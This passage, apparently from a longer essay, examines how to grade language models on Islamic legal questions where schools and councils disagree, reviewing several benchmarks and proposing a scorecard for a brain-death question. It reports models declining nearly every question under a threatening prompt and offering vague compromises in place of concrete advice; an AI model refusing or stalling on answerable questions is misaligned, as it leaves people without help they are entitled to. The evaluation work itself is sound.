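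These methods measure how much AI graders disagree about whether an answer meets a shared rubric, but the jurists disagree about what the rubric should say. If a developer gives two AI graders the Amman rubric, both will probably give answer A full marks with high confidence. The measured disagreement is then zero, although four of the nine experts reject the answer. The opposite mistake is also possible. Without a rubric that settles the matter, a grader might be undecided between 1 and 5 because there are two schools, and the confidence formula would treat it as unreliable.

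A developer can use both the disagreement among graders and the disagreement between jurists by keeping them separate. Several AI graders score each answer with the Amman rubric, and training on that rubric skips any answer whose scores are too far apart. The graders then score the answers with the Makkah rubric, and the same rule applies. Any remaining difference between the two rewards comes mainly from the jurists, and the rule doesn't remove it because it only compares scores from the same rubric.

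## Scoring a model on questions that divide the panel

A developer also has to test the finished model, and most tests allow only one correct answer per question, which works badly when experts disagree. Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) ask in *Sacred or Synthetic?* whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet once did so for a distant king. Abu Hanifa and Malik regarded this as a privilege unique to the Prophet, so the Hanafi and Maliki schools don't prescribe the prayer. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal saw no evidence of that, and their schools do prescribe it.

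If the answer key follows the Hanafi school, a model that answers perfectly according to Shafi'i law would lose a mark wherever the two schools differ, and those lost marks would look like ignorance.

Evaluators can score such questions in four main ways. They can accept any answer that a recognised school would give, or name a school and ask for its answer. They can also give marks for covering the main positions, or ask the model the question many times and compare the spread of its answers with the panel's.

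### Accepting any recognised answer

The most lenient rule gives full marks for any ruling that a recognised school would defend. *SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports using this rule on disputed questions. Its benchmark tests financial knowledge in Arabic and includes 2,000 questions adapted from fatwas, the published answers of muftis. Models answer in their own words, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compares each answer with a reference and awards up to 10 points. The average scores were 9.2 for Gemini 3 Flash, 8.8 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.1 for GPT-5.

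Elbadry and colleagues found some disagreement between schools on 26% of these questions. On 289 of them, or 14.4%, the rulings conflict outright, for example because one school permits what another forbids. Their breakdown by topic lists only eight topics, with 1,792 questions and 275 disputes, which leaves 208 questions and 14 disputes unaccounted for. The benchmark's three other topics, charitable endowments and two kinds of partnership, make up about a tenth of the full collection of fatwas. They probably account for the gap, so the 14.4% figure holds.

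If anything, one in seven underestimates the share of disputed questions. Elbadry and colleagues counted a question as disputed only if its reference answer mentioned the dispute, and eight of the thirteen websites that supplied the fatwas are Saudi. If a mufti gave only his own school's ruling, a disputed question would not be counted.

This also weakens the lenient rule. Under the grading instructions, an answer earns up to four points for giving the same central ruling as the reference, and the grader must flag contradictions. The instructions don't mention other schools, so an answer that gives another school's ruling is protected only if the reference includes that ruling. If the reference states only that commercial insurance is forbidden, a model that permits it for al-Zarqa's reasons will lose most of its points.

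Elbadry and colleagues looked for such cases among 500 wrong answers from across the benchmark and concluded that the failures were genuine. About 25% were wrong rulings and 12% involved fabricated evidence. But the reviewers used the same references, so they could have missed a legitimate ruling that was missing from a reference.

The benchmark also has a multiple-choice version of the 2,000 questions, with one correct option each. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 91.75%, GPT-5 90.75% and Gemini 3 Flash 89.90%. First and third place are 37 questions apart. If one in eight of the disputed questions included another school's ruling among the options marked wrong, that alone could change the order.

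Even a perfect version of the lenient rule would give full marks on the son's question to a model that told every family to follow Amman, including families that follow Makkah.

### Naming the school

Atif and colleagues avoid the problem by naming a school in every question. They wrote 120 questions on worship and family life and asked six models for the ruling of each Sunni school, in English and Arabic. GPT-4o did best, with 46% of its answers fully correct in English and 28% in Arabic. In English, it was right on 56% of the Hanafi rulings but only 37% of the Maliki ones, possibly because there is more Hanafi material online. A developer who tested it only on Hanafi law would have missed its lower accuracy on Maliki law.

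GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models know more. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 3,200 multiple-choice questions about Islamic law, many of which name a school. Gemini 3 Flash got 89.1% right, GPT-5.2 85.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 72.7%. GPT-4o itself scored 78.5%, so the multiple-choice format probably explains part of the improvement, since recognising a ruling is easier than stating one.

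*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) covers seven schools, including two Shia ones. Its 718 questions come from 38 law books, and the model is told which book, author and school each question concerns, so it is fair to score against a single reference answer. GPT-5 did best, with 67.7% correct, but 21.3% of its answers contained invented material. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 31% right. Most of the questions test recall, and 267 only ask whether a named book discusses a topic. Only five ask the model to compare schools, and the son needs that comparison if he doesn't know which council his family follows.

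Another 51 questions contain a false assumption, for instance that a famous Hanafi book is a Maliki one. The open model GPT-OSS-120B accepted the assumption in 44 of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted it in four. A test on brain death should include a question of this kind, such as "Since the Amman council requires the heart to stop, is my father still alive?", because a model that accepts the premise misinforms the son whichever council he follows.

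Naming a school makes the test clear, but it can conflict with the other rules. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme may lower an answer from "fully correct" to "partly correct" for including extra relevant information. A model could therefore lose marks for giving the Maliki ruling and adding that the Hanafis disagree. Many users also won't name a school. Elmahjub and colleagues cite Malaysian scholars who recommend that an AI system either say which school it follows or present answers from several sources.

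### The school a model chooses by default

Abdelaal and colleagues also tested what models do when nobody names a school. They wrote 800 questions with four options each, one from each Sunni school, and removed the school labels. The model had to reply with a single letter. A model with no preference would pick each school about 25% of the time.

| Model | Reported choices |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Almost even (chi-squared 0.32) |
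| GPT-5.1 | Hanbali option 35.6% of the time |
| Models specialised in Arabic | Hanafi option 32–33% of the time |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Uneven (chi-squared 16.06) |

The chi-squared statistic grows as the choices move away from an even split. Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing 26 models. That can't be right if the percentages cover all 800 questions. GPT-5.1 would have chosen the Hanbali option about 285 times instead of the expected 200, which by itself adds 85² / 200 = 36 to its chi-squared. A preference that strong would miss significance only if the test used fewer than about 250 questions. The figures suggest that models have different defaults, but they are a poor basis for ranking models by bias.

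Another difficulty is that options from different schools can give the same ruling. In one question, a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian. The Hanafi option calls the marriage valid, and the other three call it invalid in slightly different words. A model that would answer "invalid" has to choose between three wordings, and the test counts its choice as a preference for one school. A model that chose all four options equally often would call the marriage invalid three times out of four.

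An even split is a reasonable check on whether training has favoured one school, but it is the wrong ideal for someone who follows a school. A model that splits evenly picks her school's option only a quarter of the time, and over several questions it gives her a mixture of schools, the patching that jurists warn against. A model that always followed the Maliki school would fail the even-split test, but it would suit Malikis well and could warn everyone else that its answers follow that school.

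### Matching the panel's shares

A developer could aim for a model whose answers match the panel's split instead of an even one. If six of nine jurists follow the Amman ruling and three follow the Makkah ruling, the model would tell two-thirds of sons that their father was dead and one-third that he was not yet dead.

This works for predicting what a panel would say, but it is a bad way to answer individuals. If users divide between the councils as the panel does, the chance that a son hears his own council's ruling is (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 56%. Always giving Amman's ruling would raise that to 67%, and asking the son which council he follows would raise it to 100% if he knows.

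The comparison makes more sense for a large body of text. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares book reviews by people with reviews by language models. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as a series of imagined people, its reviews covered 98% of the topics in the human reviews, in roughly similar proportions. But all the models covered far fewer of the perspectives, or combinations of points, in the human reviews. Similarly, a model could mention heartbeat, brain function and doubt without combining them into either council's argument.

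### Covering the range of reasonable views

Researchers call an answer Overton-pluralistic if it covers the range of reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) credits the term to Sorensen and colleagues (2024), who distinguish Overton pluralism from distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers match the spread of opinion in a population.

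*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two formulas, which need to go together:

coverage = recognised views in the answer / all recognised views

validity = recognised views in the answer / all views in the answer

An answer that reports both Amman and Makkah scores 1 for coverage and 1 for validity. If it adds two positions that no jurist holds, coverage stays at 1 but validity falls to 0.5. An answer that reports only Amman has a coverage of 0.5 and a validity of 1. If an answer neither takes nor reports a position, its coverage is 0 and its validity is undefined, because the formula divides by zero.

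Someone has to decide which views count as recognised. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two recent approaches. In OvertonBench, people judge how well an answer represents their viewpoint. PluralEval extracts opinions from online crowd discussions, and a model checks which ones the answer expresses. The crowd's opinions may include plain mistakes, so they suit a question about public attitudes better than one about what a council ruled.

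The grader's instructions affect the score too. *OP-Bench*, a test with 60 questions, groups people by their opinions and has a grader model predict, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well an answer would represent each person. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used it to test models trained to give several views in one answer, but the researchers rewrote the grader's instructions to suit such answers and treated the result as a separate test. Scores from the two versions shouldn't be ranked together.

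A coverage score also doesn't identify the missing views. *Narrowing the Horizon* criticises earlier studies for not discussing which topics models include or leave out. A model that covers 80% of views on every question is less worrying than one that covers every view except those of a single school, though both could have the same average score.

### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

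*MoReBench* (2025) instead grades the argument and ignores the verdict. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for its 1,000 dilemmas. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and gave each a weight from −3 to 3, with negative weights for things an answer should avoid. A second expert reviewed the list. In a dilemma about using an AI chess tutor, for example, a good argument should mention that relying on the tutor could stunt students' own thinking and make them lose games.

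To check that the rubrics didn't favour one side, the researchers had experts write two strong essays for each of 30 cases. Essays in the first group argued for a conclusion chosen at random, and those in the second argued for the opposite one. The first group averaged 0.53 and the second 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the averages would be close even if every rubric favoured one side, because the favoured essay would be in the first group about half the time. Comparing the two essays within each case would be a better test.

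Qwen3-235B met 65.1% of the criteria for weighing considerations against one another, GPT-5 met 51.5%, Claude Opus 4.1 met 43.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 26.9%. The scores for these 2025 models cover their reasoning before the final answer, though for some models only a summary of that reasoning was available.

In a separate set of 150 dilemmas, models had to reason within a named moral theory, much as Atif and colleagues name a school. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics and 64.8% on utilitarianism, but 58.0% on Aristotle's virtue ethics. So users may get better help with some theories than with others.

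*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) questions whether low scores on this benchmark mean poor reasoning. It has models write rubrics, as the philosophers did, and regrades the original answers with revised and model-written rubrics. There is good reason for doubt, since even the experts' strongest essays scored only a little over 0.5 out of 1. Two good philosophers might list different considerations, and an answer that omits some of them isn't necessarily worse.

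Grading the argument works well when the user wants help thinking through a dilemma. But the son's question has a definite answer in each council's law, so a well-argued reply that gets either ruling wrong would mislead him.

### When a fringe view looks like an equal

Critics of coverage scores worry about false balance. If a test rewards every additional view, a model can raise its score by presenting a position that almost nobody holds as one side of an even debate. Suppose one of the nine jurists thinks nobody may switch off the ventilator, as a few scholars do. If an answer gives his view the same standing as that of the other eight, a family could conclude that jurists are evenly divided and continue treatment for that reason.

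The validity formula penalises views outside the recognised list, but within the list it counts a view with one supporter as much as a view with eight. Requiring a minimum number of votes for each view helps, as does showing the vote count next to each position.

Defenders of minority views can object that a vote count doesn't distinguish a fringe opinion from the position of a small school of thought. Al-Zarqa's view on insurance, for example, lost the vote but remained a recognised opinion. If the other members check a lone dissenter's reasons and find no errors, the model may mention the view as a minority opinion, but it should not give it equal weight with the majority view.

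Sounding neutral is also different from representing people. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which answers that seemed more politically neutral tended to score lower on coverage of viewpoints (a moderate negative correlation).

### When a model avoids the question

A model can also describe every view without giving useful advice. *MoReBench* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often recommended a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. Opus met 32% of the criteria for a helpful outcome and Sonnet met 39%, compared with 71% for GPT-5 mini. But the quoted example from Opus is a plan to "provide a balanced analysis", and the final answer may have been more practical.

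Elbadry and colleagues found that human fatwas were most often about 50 words long and models' answers about 300, without a matching gain in accuracy. They interpret the extra length as a sign of uncertainty, but models write long answers to many kinds of question.

Saying "I don't know" is a different kind of non-answer, and sometimes the right one. Atif and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt and warned them that a mistake would send them to jail. On 48 Arabic questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to answer about 90% of the time, was right on 9%, and was wrong on about 1%, or at most one question. In English, GPT-4o never declined and got about 45% wrong.

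Whether declining nearly every question counts as good behaviour depends on the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *w* points. With a sterner version of the warning, GPT-4o declined 38% of the Arabic questions, got 30% wrong and got 32% right, so it would score 0.32 − 0.30*w*. Gemini, under the milder warning, would score 0.09 − 0.01*w*, which is higher if *w* is more than about 0.8. A test that penalises mistakes heavily should therefore also report how many questions the model answered.

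Most models have the opposite fault. In the tests by Elmahjub and colleagues, the leading models got about a third of the questions wrong or only partly right, but declined to answer fewer than 4%.

"I don't know" is an appropriate answer when the model doesn't know what a school holds, but a poor one when it could explain the positions in a dispute. If the son asks about his father, a model that knows both rulings should state them, and a model that knows only one should say that it isn't sure about the other.

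### A scorecard for the son's question

Suppose the same nine jurists, six who side with the Amman council and three with the Makkah council, agree on the medical facts. Eight would let the family withdraw life support, and one would not. Before the vote, the developer decided that a position needs at least two supporters to count as recognised. The son hasn't said which council his family follows.

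Answers A and B each give one ruling on whether the father is dead, without reasons. C gives both rulings with reasons, and D gives neither. All four tell the son that his family may withdraw life support. E lists both rulings on death and both views on the ventilator as equal options, and offers no further guidance.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurists whose ruling on death appears | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
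| Recognised rulings on death that appear | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Rulings with their supporters' own reasons | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| One-vote view shown as an equal? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Says what the family can do now? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

E looks as good as C on the first two rows, but they differ on the last three, so the developer should publish the rows instead of a total.

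The first row uses the vote shares, and the second protects the minority. By votes alone, A scores higher than B because more of the panel agrees with it, although each answer omits one recognised ruling. The shares describe only these nine jurists, so the model shouldn't tell the son that two-thirds of Muslim scholars consider his father dead.

The reasons come from the panel's records. The Makkah side's reason is that doubt doesn't remove certainty, so an answer that says only "some scholars are more cautious" earns nothing on that row. A Makkah jurist should check a sample of the grader's marks, because she can best tell whether an answer states her reason or a weaker version of it. Any answer that misreports a ruling fails, however well it does on the other rows.

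The developer should also test versions of the question in which the son names his council. If he follows Makkah, B becomes a good answer and A becomes a bad one, while C is acceptable if it makes clear which ruling is his. The developer can find the model's default by repeating the version that names no council, perhaps twenty times. If fourteen of the replies resemble A and six resemble C, the model usually gives Amman's ruling without telling the son that another exists.

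Some replies will ask the son which council his family follows. Such a reply would score almost nothing under the table, although asking may be the best way to begin. The test should therefore continue the conversation, have the son answer "Makkah" in one run and "I don't know" in another, and score what the model tells him next.
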